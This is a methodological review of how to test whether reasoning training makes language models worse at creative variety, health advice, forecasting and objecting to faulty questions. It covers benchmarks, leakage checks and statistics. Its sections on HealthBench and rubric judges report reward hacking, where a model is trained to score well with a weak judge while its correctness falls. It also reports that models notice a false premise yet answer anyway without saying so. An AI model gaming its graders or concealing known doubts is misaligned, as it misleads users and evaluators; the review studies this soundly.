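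Other measures estimate how close texts are in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, giving 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues sent 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times each, with high randomness. The average similarity between a model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

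Tutone and colleagues measured how far apart in meaning the sentences within each story were. Readers tended to give slightly lower creativity ratings to stories whose sentences were farther apart, so greater distance isn't necessarily better.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tried to count ideas directly. The benchmark draws ten answers to each prompt and counts the distinct ones. It treats two answers as the same if a user who has seen one would gain little from the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as distinct. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier matched their labels on 79% of the remaining 100.

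GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. The researchers, a small group from one university, also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family, but newer models weren't always less varied than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro averaged 2.25 distinct answers, up from 1.85 for its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

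Over a longer period, models from different companies do seem to have become more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using 1 minus cosine similarity as the distance. For prompts asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each prompt once, so the results can't show whether any one model repeats itself more.

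### Why raw variety misleads

Removing bad answers lowers measured variety even if no good idea disappears. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are nonsense. Two sensible answers are 0.3 apart on average, while any pair that includes nonsense is 0.9 apart. The average distance over all pairs is about 0.52. If training replaces the nonsense with answers like the sensible ones, the average drops to 0.3, a fall of more than 40%, even though users would prefer the new answers. This could explain part of the trend that Patel and colleagues found, because they did not filter answers for quality.

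A narrower range of phrasing can also look like a loss of ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two replies to one prompt already share a topic, a rough length and a tone. From the replies of 43 models in the *Artificial Hivemind* project, they picked out pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest. The only comparison Jiang and colleagues had given was the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, which they describe as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline.

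An embedding measure of spread can also rise without a clear increase in the variety of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for unexpected imagery, one such measure more than tripled. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change within the noise.

Even a count of ideas depends on the rules for counting. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used an AI model to label the images in the replies. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of images was 6.2 across all replies but 1.9 among replies that gave only one metaphor, because some models offered several in one reply. The river's frequency is not necessarily a sign of damage, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. A fair test needs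 human answers to the same prompt. The researchers tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Having models choose instead of write keeps phrasing from affecting the comparison. Nakayashiki and Watanabe asked models to rank an article's sentences by importance. After accounting for sentence position and length, the top choices of two 2024 models overlapped by about 6%, compared with 18% for two 2026 models and 4% for two human readers. This is better evidence that newer models make more similar choices. However, the newer models also agreed more with human readers, about as much as readers agree with each other, so part of the convergence was an improvement.

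### Counting only good answers

A better measure gives no credit for variety that nobody would want. Zhang and colleagues do this by imagining a user who looks at one answer after another and has an 80% chance of asking for the next each time. Each new answer earns its quality score, from 1 to 10, and a repeat earns nothing. With *k* answers and a patience of *p*,

utility = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*^*k*) × Σ *p*^(*i* − 1) × *new*_i × *u*_i,

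where *u*_i is the quality of answer *i*, and *new*_i is 1 if the answer is distinct from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. With ten answers and a patience of 0.8, the first answer has a weight of 0.224 and the tenth 0.03. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times therefore scores 2.24 out of 10.

| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
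| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.85 | 2.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama-3.2-1B was the most varied of the 20 models but ranked 15th on utility, because many of its answers were poor. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.0 Pro, variety rose while utility fell slightly. The ranking also depends on how many alternatives the user wants. Larger models did better when only the first answer counted, and relatively worse as users wanted more.

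Utility still gives a weak answer some credit. A stricter measure sets a quality bar, discards everything below it and counts the distinct ideas that remain. For example, an old model's 20 answers might contain 12 distinct ideas, five of them good enough to use, while a new model's 20 contain eight, seven of them good enough. Raw variety has fallen, but the user has more usable ideas to choose from. Both models must produce the same number of answers, since a longer list will usually contain more ideas.

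Changing the quality threshold can reverse a comparison. On the unusual-uses test, Haase found that all the models tested beat the average person, yet only 0.28% of their answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers. A tester should therefore report results at several thresholds and check who or what applied them. Zhang and colleagues took their quality scores from a reward model, which may favour some styles over others. Before anyone counts the ideas, blind readers could instead set the threshold by marking which answers they would use.

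## Judgement: expert rubrics and questions settled later

Researchers who test judgement look at whether a model weighs considerations sensibly, notices when a question rests on a mistake, gives sound advice and puts reasonable odds on future events. Advice, unlike fiction, can be plainly bad, but these tests still lack an answer key. In its place, researchers have tried criteria written by experts, events that later settle the question, and faulty questions that the model should object to.

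### HealthBench and the length of answers

The best-known expert rubric is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) describes 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, developed by 262 physicians in 60 countries. For a question about a child's fever, one criterion might award points for listing the signs that call for a doctor, and another might deduct points for a wrong dose. A grading model decides which criteria the answer meets, so the physicians' judgement affects the score only through the rubric.

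A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company therefore reports a second score, adjusted for length:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000)/500,

where length is in characters. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, which is 2,222 over the limit, so it loses 2.99 × 4.444, or 13.3 points. GPT-5's answers were only 904 characters over, which costs it 5.4 points.

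| Model | Raw score | Mean length | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | −5.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | −13.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | −1.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | +1.4 | 57.0 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the same answers show a small gain on the raw score and a large decline on the adjusted one. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the raw score falls and the adjusted score rises. (GPT-6 Astra then improved on both, with 56.9 raw and 58.3 adjusted, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).)

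GPT-5.1's reversal depends less on the exact size of the length penalty than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. GPT-5.1 gained 1.1 raw points by writing 1,318 more characters, so any penalty above about 0.42 points per 500 characters turns its gain into a loss. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2.8 raw points while writing 549 fewer characters, so it comes out ahead only if the penalty is above about 2.55. OpenAI's penalty is 2.99, but with a penalty of 2.5 the model would have shown a small regression.

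OpenAI argues that needlessly long answers are less useful to patients and clinicians, and that a developer could raise scores by lengthening answers without improving them. In a Scale AI experiment that supports this, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*) trained a small instruction-tuned model on medical questions, using rubric scores as the reward. Three frontier models judging with the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. AI judges usually favour long answers, so that bias can't explain why the judges without rubrics preferred the shorter ones.

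Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics reward. Experts can easily list what an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the rubric weight rewards including something. The length effect also appears without training. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), asking two models for more detailed answers raised their scores.

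The objection to the adjustment is that longer answers tend to contain more content. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) had models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade one another's answers. Within each question, longer answers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. But models that wrote more overall did not score higher overall, and Lin concludes that the graders were not rewarding length itself. If the same is true of HealthBench, a flat deduction for length penalizes thorough answers as much as padded ones.

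Short answers can also leave out what matters. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system built for HealthBench Professional, a related test for clinicians' questions. The system's answers of under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, against 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. Short answers may have gone to harder questions, so this doesn't prove that brevity lowered the scores. But OpenAI's formula gives such answers a bonus and, applied literally, would give a blank reply 12 points.

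It seems best to report both scores and to trust a change most when it holds under any reasonable length penalty. HealthBench Professional has two such changes. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the raw score fell from 51.0 to 48.0 although the answers got longer, so performance regressed with or without a penalty. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the raw score rose from 57.2 to 64.1 while the answers got shorter, so a penalty would not erase the improvement. OpenAI considers this test more informative than the original, which it thinks is approaching a "noise ceiling", where score differences between strong models are weak evidence of differences in quality. That may be right, but the view also suits OpenAI, whose raw score on the original fell by 7.5 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

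Scores from different reports are even harder to compare. An earlier OpenAI chart gives gpt-5-thinking 67.2 on HealthBench, about four points more than the GPT-5.6 card gives GPT-5. On HealthBench Hard, a more difficult version, OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol an adjusted score of 33.1, but the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, gives it 41.2. The settings probably differed. This eight-point gap for the same named model is much larger than most changes between OpenAI's successive releases.

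Lin's experiment also shows that nearly all of the rubrics' benefit came from the official answer, a limit that matters more for judgement than length does. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer left the grading about as reliable as before. Removing the official answer too cut reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers) from 0.888 to 0.628. On six questions that had never had a published rubric, most of them free-form writing, the graders gave every answer much the same mark. A rubric may work well for medicine because physicians agree on much of what a good answer contains, but it would work less well for a question on which experts disagree.

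### Forecasts

Forecasting questions are settled by later events, so nobody has to write an answer key. The Brier score used in calibration tests works here too, but it has to be compared with a baseline. If 30% of the questions resolve as "yes", a forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.21 without reading them.

The forecasting platform Metaculus instead compares two forecasters directly. On a yes-or-no question, A's score against B is 100 × ln(*p*_A/*p*_B), where *p*_A and *p*_B are the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred. If A gave it 60% and B gave it 80%, A scores −29. A score of zero means they did equally well.

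The main threat to forecasting tests is leakage. If a question has already been settled, the model may have seen the outcome in its training data or may find it through a web search, and then it isn't forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* rejects several claims of superhuman forecasting as inconclusive partly for this reason. *Hindcast* (2026) prevents leakage through search by limiting models to an archive that stops the day before each prediction market closes, but this can't remove what a model learned in training. The cleanest remedy is to ask the questions before the events happen and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

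One comparison of model generations did find a decline. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or background information. On the questions they classed as later than the models' training data, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.192, significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1's 0.183 (lower is better). Forecasting the average rate for every question would have scored 0.216, so the newer model lost more than a quarter of the older one's advantage over that simple rule. Sonnet 4.6 was also slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5, but the difference could be due to chance.

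Li and colleagues counted any question settled from 30 June 2025 onwards as new, but they list a training cutoff of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. These newer models may therefore have seen some of the outcomes in training. Such leakage should have helped them, so it is unlikely to explain the decline and could even have hidden part of it.

A better reason for caution is that, by the category figures, about 60% of the loss came from geopolitics, politics and finance, which together had only 112 of the roughly 1,500 questions. Markets in these fields often depend on the same few events, so a couple of bad forecasts can count many times, but the significance test treated the questions as independent. The result is therefore some evidence of a regression in forecasting from memory, but not strong evidence, and the test can't show what in the training caused it.

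Tests that let models look things up give more favourable results. In Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, 65 in-house bots forecast events of early 2026, using the same prompt with different models and, in most cases, the same news search. Eight pairs of bots differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the version that reasoned more won in all eight. If the extra reasoning made no difference, that would happen about once in 256 tries, although the pairs shared questions and so were not fully independent. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 when the model reasoned more. This is evidence about the effect of reasoning longer when answering, but it doesn't show how reasoning training affects a model's judgement.

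The same ranking shows no clear trend from one OpenAI model to the next. The older o3 scored 8.5, and at high effort GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 and GPT-5.2 scored 8.6. Their margins of error overlap widely.

Complete forecasting systems have improved much more clearly. Metaculus also compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, whose predictions the bots couldn't see. The bots' average score against the professionals rose from −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.3 in spring 2026. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20.0 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.3 means about 1% less. The best systems combine several models with search and other software, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the models.

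In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. In the institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081.

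Both halves of the parity claim have drawn objections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute lists the same caveat. The other objection concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that 442 forecasters would have done better by copying that price, and that none clearly beat it. A good score on such questions may partly reflect a willingness to leave a sensible market price unchanged.

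The only significant loss in forecasting appeared when models had to answer from memory, and it was much smaller than the gains from search and extra reasoning. These results don't fit a general decline in forecasting.

### Questions that call for an objection

A question can also be faulty. Someone may ask why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he didn't), or ask for a total without giving a price. The tester knows that the right response is to point out the fault, and this serves as a kind of answer key.

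*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of a regression. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, missing information or no known answer. It found that reasoning training made models an average of 24% worse at declining to answer. The loss appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train these models to reason.

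Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found more mixed results. They turned about 13,000 claims into increasingly insistent requests, from neutral questions to demands for an article with citations proving the claim. They ran the same models with reasoning on and with it off (or set to minimal, for GPT-5 Mini). An AI judge that agreed well with human annotators classified each response as supporting the claim, rejecting it or staying neutral. The right response was to reject a false claim and to stay neutral on a mixed one, where the evidence points both ways. The table shows the percentage of right responses.

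| Model | False claims, reasoning off | False claims, reasoning on | Mixed claims, reasoning off | Mixed claims, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1 | 58.1 | 25.7 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7 | 67.2 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3 | 68.3 | 22.1 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6 | 73.2 | 18.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 73.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

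With reasoning on, all six models rejected more false claims, but they still failed to reject 26% to 42% of them. On mixed claims, four of the six did worse, and even the best was right less than a fifth of the time. Sathyanathan and colleagues attribute both changes to the models taking a side more often when they reasoned. Some of the neutral answers given without reasoning may have been vague and correct only by chance. Even so, a person who asks about a disputed claim is more likely to get a confident verdict with reasoning on.

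The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Kirichenko and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning training. Sathyanathan and colleagues switched reasoning off in models that had already had this training, which doesn't return them to their state before it. Reasoning training could make a model less willing to object, while letting the trained model think still helps it spot a falsehood.

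The models often seem to detect the problem and answer anyway. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses that supported false claims and found doubts in the model's reasoning in 57% of them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem can't be solved but don't state this. That looks more like a change in default behavior than a loss of ability. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward can restore some of the missing objections.

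Deciding when a model ought to object also takes judgement. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a problem that leaves out the price. When told that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it couldn't work out the total in dollars. When told "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it answered 42. The paper counts this as a failure because the price was made up, but most people would take "given that" as permission to use the figure. In questions about a passage of text, models sometimes claimed that the passage contained the invented fact, which is a clearer failure. A fair test also needs to include sound questions as well as faulty ones, because otherwise a model that objected to everything would get full marks.

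### Philosophy and strategy

A false premise has a known correction, but "Which moral theory is correct?" has no agreed answer to mark against. A model that treats such a question as settled makes a mistake that none of these tests would catch. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* identifies this habit as one that nobody seems to have measured. Strategic advice is also hard to mark, because a company follows a plan only once, and even if the plan fails, the alternative might have failed too.

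The essay proposes that AI companies keep checkpoints from before and after each major kind of training, and that trained philosophers and researchers grade their answers. The graders would judge the reasoning more than the conclusion, checking whether the model noticed a trap in the question, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. They would also grade the best of many attempts, so that a checkpoint that only sometimes produces good ideas would get credit for them. Researchers could start without any company's help by using open model families that come in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions.

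The graders would need to work blind, and even then they might recognize the later model by its style. Experts may also disagree about good philosophy as much as readers do about good fiction, in which case the test would need many questions and several graders for each. RLVR would not necessarily be the cause of a difference between checkpoints. The essay warns that companies mix the stages of training, and that even a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning has probably learned to imitate the reasoning of older models trained with it.

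## Leaked questions, selected questions and noise

All the tests described so far depend on a particular set of questions. The scores can show a false decline or hide a real one if one model saw the questions in training, if the tester picked them because one model got them wrong, or if there are too few of them.

### Leaks and how testers look for them

Suppose two models each answer 70% of unfamiliar questions correctly and 95% of those they saw in training. If half of a test had leaked into the older model's training data only, that model would score 82.5% and the newer one 70%, a false decline of 12.5 points. Suppose instead that the newer model had slipped to 65% on unfamiliar questions, but half of the test had leaked into its training data only. It would score 80% against the older model's 70%, so a 5-point decline would look like a 10-point improvement.

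The second case is probably more common, because a public test has had longer to spread across the web by the time a developer gathers text for a newer model. The first case can happen when a developer cleans its data more thoroughly than before. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) notes that Olmo 3's developers removed benchmark questions from the later stages of its training, but not from the first stage. On a factual test, a model that has learned a fact should get credit for it. But if it learned the tested facts from leaked questions, its score no longer represents its knowledge of similar facts.

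Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look in a model's behaviour for signs that test questions leaked. Tu and colleagues gave models only the first 80%, 60% or 40% of a mathematics problem and had them continue it, choosing the most likely next token at each step. They checked whether the model reproduced the missing words and reached the right answer. The table shows how often models answered correctly after seeing 80% of each problem. MATH-500 is an older public test, and AIME 2025 was new.

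| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (small model) | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 58.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0% | 3.3% |

Tu and colleagues repeated the test on SimpleQA to see whether Qwen models are just good at finishing questions. Qwen2.5-32B reproduced the exact ending of a question 23% of the time, Llama 20%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 12%. They conclude that the older mathematics tests probably overlap substantially with some Qwen models' training data.

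The conclusion is probably right, but these correct answers are weak evidence for it. In the same paper's standard tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 6.6% of AIME 2025 when it saw the whole problems, so its score had little room to fall. Anand also found that cutting MATH-500 problems at 80% of their length removes eight words or fewer from 73% of them, and a model may not need those words to solve the problem.

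It is better evidence of a leak if a model can reproduce the rest of a question from a shorter opening. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), whose method Tu and colleagues followed, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. According to Anand, when the model was given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word, but almost none of the problems published after its training.

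Anand measured the method's false alarm rate on AIME 2026, which is newer than all seven models in the experiment. Given 80% of a problem, the models still reproduced the exact ending 6.2% of the time, because many AIME problems end with a short, predictable request such as "Find m+n". Given 60% or less, they never did. Anand also compared each completion with those of other model families, since an ending that any model could guess isn't evidence of a leak. For 11.4% of MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to the real ending when given 60% of the problem, while other families generally didn't. For each of the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the share was at most 1.6%.

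The method can also miss leaks. DeepSeek made one of the tested models by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate reasoning traces. This model reproduced only 2.6% of the endings, compared with 54.6% for its base model. It may have lost the exact wording but kept the advantage of having seen the questions, though Anand notes that the result doesn't prove this. A tester who compared the two could easily class the base model as contaminated and the newer one as clean, even though the newer one was built from the base model.

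For the same reason, a leak that two models share doesn't necessarily cancel out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* examines why Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the training rewards had nothing to do with correct answers. It concludes that the training mainly helped the models retrieve problems they had already memorised. The leak would raise such a model's score more after training than before.

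### Training towards a rubric or a judge

A story prompt has no correct answer to leak, but a developer can still train a model to satisfy the test's public rubric or known judge, even where the rubric or judge is wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this develops over time. They used GPT-4o-mini to mark a small model's answers against rubrics during training. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger judges from different companies also marked the model's answers to a fixed set of test questions. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Of the criteria GPT-4o-mini newly credited, the share that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. In these cases, the answer often met only half of a two-part criterion, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

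With a stronger marker, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with the weaker marker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Judged by GPT-4o-mini's scores, the model would have appeared to improve between those two checkpoints.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs a similar check by having both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company score the model every 20 steps. A fixed bias in either judge can't widen the gap between their scores, so a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular.

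A model can pick up a judge's preferences from its training text, without training on the judge's scores. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two small base models on 30,000 responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. For each pair of judges, they calculated the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student (the model trained on its responses) exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess reached 37% on Arena-Hard, so a student won roughly twice as often when its own teacher was the judge. With GPT-4o and Llama, the excess was close to zero, perhaps because those two judges have similar preferences. The bias was largest on subjective questions.

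This could easily distort a comparison of two generations of models. If a developer trained the older generation on text from one company's model and the newer generation on text from another's, a judge from the first company might score the newer generation's writing lower than the older's, while a judge from the second might score it higher. Fresh prompts would not help, because the model has learned a style, not the answers to particular questions.

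### Questions chosen for a model's mistakes

Test builders often discard questions that current models answer easily. This makes the test harder, but it also makes the choice of questions depend on the mistakes of the particular models they used.

Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good, and each errs at random on 20% of questions. A tester asks the old model 1,000 questions and keeps the 200 it got wrong. If the tester scores the old model on its original answers, its error rate is 100%. The new model gets about 40 of the 200 wrong, an error rate of 20%, so it seems to make 80% fewer errors even though it is no better. If the tester had kept the new model's mistakes instead, the results would have shown an equally large decline. A collection of embarrassing failures by a new release is biased in this way, and OpenAI's test built from user-flagged conversations raises a similar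 problem.

When errors are random, collecting fresh answers from both models fixes the comparison. Asked the 200 questions again, the old model gets about 40 wrong, as the new model does. But some errors recur every time, such as those caused by a false belief the model has learned. Suppose each model always fails a particular 10% of questions, and the two sets overlap only as much as chance would produce. Each model also randomly fails one in nine of its remaining questions, so its overall error rate is still 20%. Of the old model's 200 mistakes, 100 are now persistent and 100 are random. When asked again, the old model fails all of the first 100 and about 11 of the others, so its error rate is 56%, compared with 20% for the new model. Repeating the questions more times would not remove that gap. The tester needs a separate set of questions, drawn without looking at either model's answers.

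Persistent errors are common enough for this to matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of 544 questions that are easy for people, includes only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong. The researchers then collected six fresh answers per question from 18 models, 16 of which came out after they had finished gathering questions. On the test's strictest measure, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times. The later models played no part in the original selection, so comparisons among them are fairer than comparisons with the panel. They are still not fully independent of the selection, because the researchers used answers from the evaluated models to help decide which questions to remove afterwards. The later models also often failed the same questions, so a company's new model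 may still share the mistakes of a related model on the panel.

SimpleQA's questions were selected in a similar way. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and continued with a question only if at least one answer was wrong. To check that the test wasn't hard only for GPT models, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models. They found it reassuring that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, less than GPT-4o's 38.2%. However, Claude declined 35% of the questions and was right more often than GPT-4o on those it answered (44.5% against 38.0%). This higher accuracy could be due to Claude's caution or to the way the questions were selected. The selection matters most when comparing GPT-4 with its successors, where it would tend to exaggerate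 progress and could hide a small decline.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests to keep only the hard questions, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Filtering lowered most scores, but scores fell most for models built from the same base as the filter, and the ranking of the other models depended on which filter was used. The remaining questions were also disproportionately ones on which human annotators disagreed. In a test of advice or philosophy, where disagreement is already common, keeping only the hard questions could leave mostly those with no clearly better answer.

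Choosing a model by its score has a similar effect, which *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls the winner's curse. If ten models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, take a 500-question test, the top score will be about 2.8 points above the true accuracy on average. If a tester then compares a new model with last year's leader using the leader's old score, the new model will look slightly worse than it is, unless the tester runs the leader again.

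### How large a difference chance can produce

For one run of 500 questions at 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a fall of less than five points is within the usual range of chance.

Pairing helps because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. If the models' results were unrelated, each would be right on about 80 questions that the other got wrong, and the standard error would be √160/500, the same 2.5 points. In practice, models tend to get the same questions wrong. If each is right on only 40 questions that the other gets wrong, the standard error is √80/500, or 1.8 points, and a fall of 3.5 points is enough to be significant.

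Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula:

SE(difference)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B,

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance when the two standard errors are equal. (Miller's own worked example says it falls by a third, which doesn't match the formula.)

Related questions, by contrast, make the simple estimate of the standard error too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple estimate. The 96 pieces in EQ-Bench's creative-writing test come from only 32 prompts, so they provide less information than 96 pieces from separate prompts would. Kaplan cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, many published declines that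 look significant may not be.

Sampling settings and the computer a model runs on can both change its score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which limits how unlikely a sampled word can be, moved it by up to 8. Running the same model on different computers changed the score by up to 8 points on a 30-question test, where each question is worth 3.3 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

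Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model give the same answer almost every time. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across questions. At normal temperature, its average accuracy is 67%. At zero temperature, it always gives its more likely answer, which is right whenever that chance exceeds one-half, so it scores 75%. Comparing an old model at zero temperature with an identical new one at normal temperature would therefore show an eight-point decline.

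Published scores are risky baselines for the same reason. The developers of Open-RS3, a small model, reported a score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, but Tu and colleagues measured 30.9% when they reran it. A newer model that scored 40% in the rerun's set-up would have looked like a regression compared with the published score, but a clear improvement compared with the rerun.

A test on which two models both do very well has little room to show a difference between them. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and Gemini 4 Carbon 95.6%, a gap that could be chance. Kelly and colleagues therefore also required a model to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. Small error rates add up over 16 answers, so the scores fell to 92.4% and 80.5%. The margins of error also grew, to about 4 and 6 points, but the gap grew more. A tester of writing could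 similarly ask how often a model produces a good story in ten attempts from ten related prompts.

### What a credible claim should report

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims that RLVR improved a model. The standard would also improve claims that a model got worse.

The standard first requires testers to give both models the same number of attempts, report results for different numbers of attempts, and do at least three runs with different random seeds. For writing, this would stop a tester from comparing the best of several stories from the old model with a single story from the new one. Results for one, five and twenty stories would also show whether the new model's advantage in quality disappears as its stories start to repeat. For forecasting, both models should also get the same search access and similar reasoning effort.

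Under the standard, testers should also report abstention rates, accuracy on the questions that both models attempted, and a calibration measure, as Tu and colleagues do in their factual comparison. A study of judgement could report how often each model declined to take a side, and compare the quality of the models' advice only on questions where both gave advice. If an AI judge scores the outputs, the tester must have the same outputs rescored under several prompts or instruction orders and publish the spread. A half-point decline in prose quality means little if rewording the judge's instructions changes the score by a full point.

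The last requirement is a contamination check. It includes searches of the training data where possible, partial prompts of several lengths, and at least one clean test whose questions models can't complete even from a long opening. In Anand's results, all seven models completed at least one AIME 2026 problem from an 80% opening, which suggests relaxing that final condition. Limiting openings to 60% would be more sensible. For writing, new prompts are easy to produce, so it would be more useful to disclose which models wrote the training text and which judges supplied rewards.

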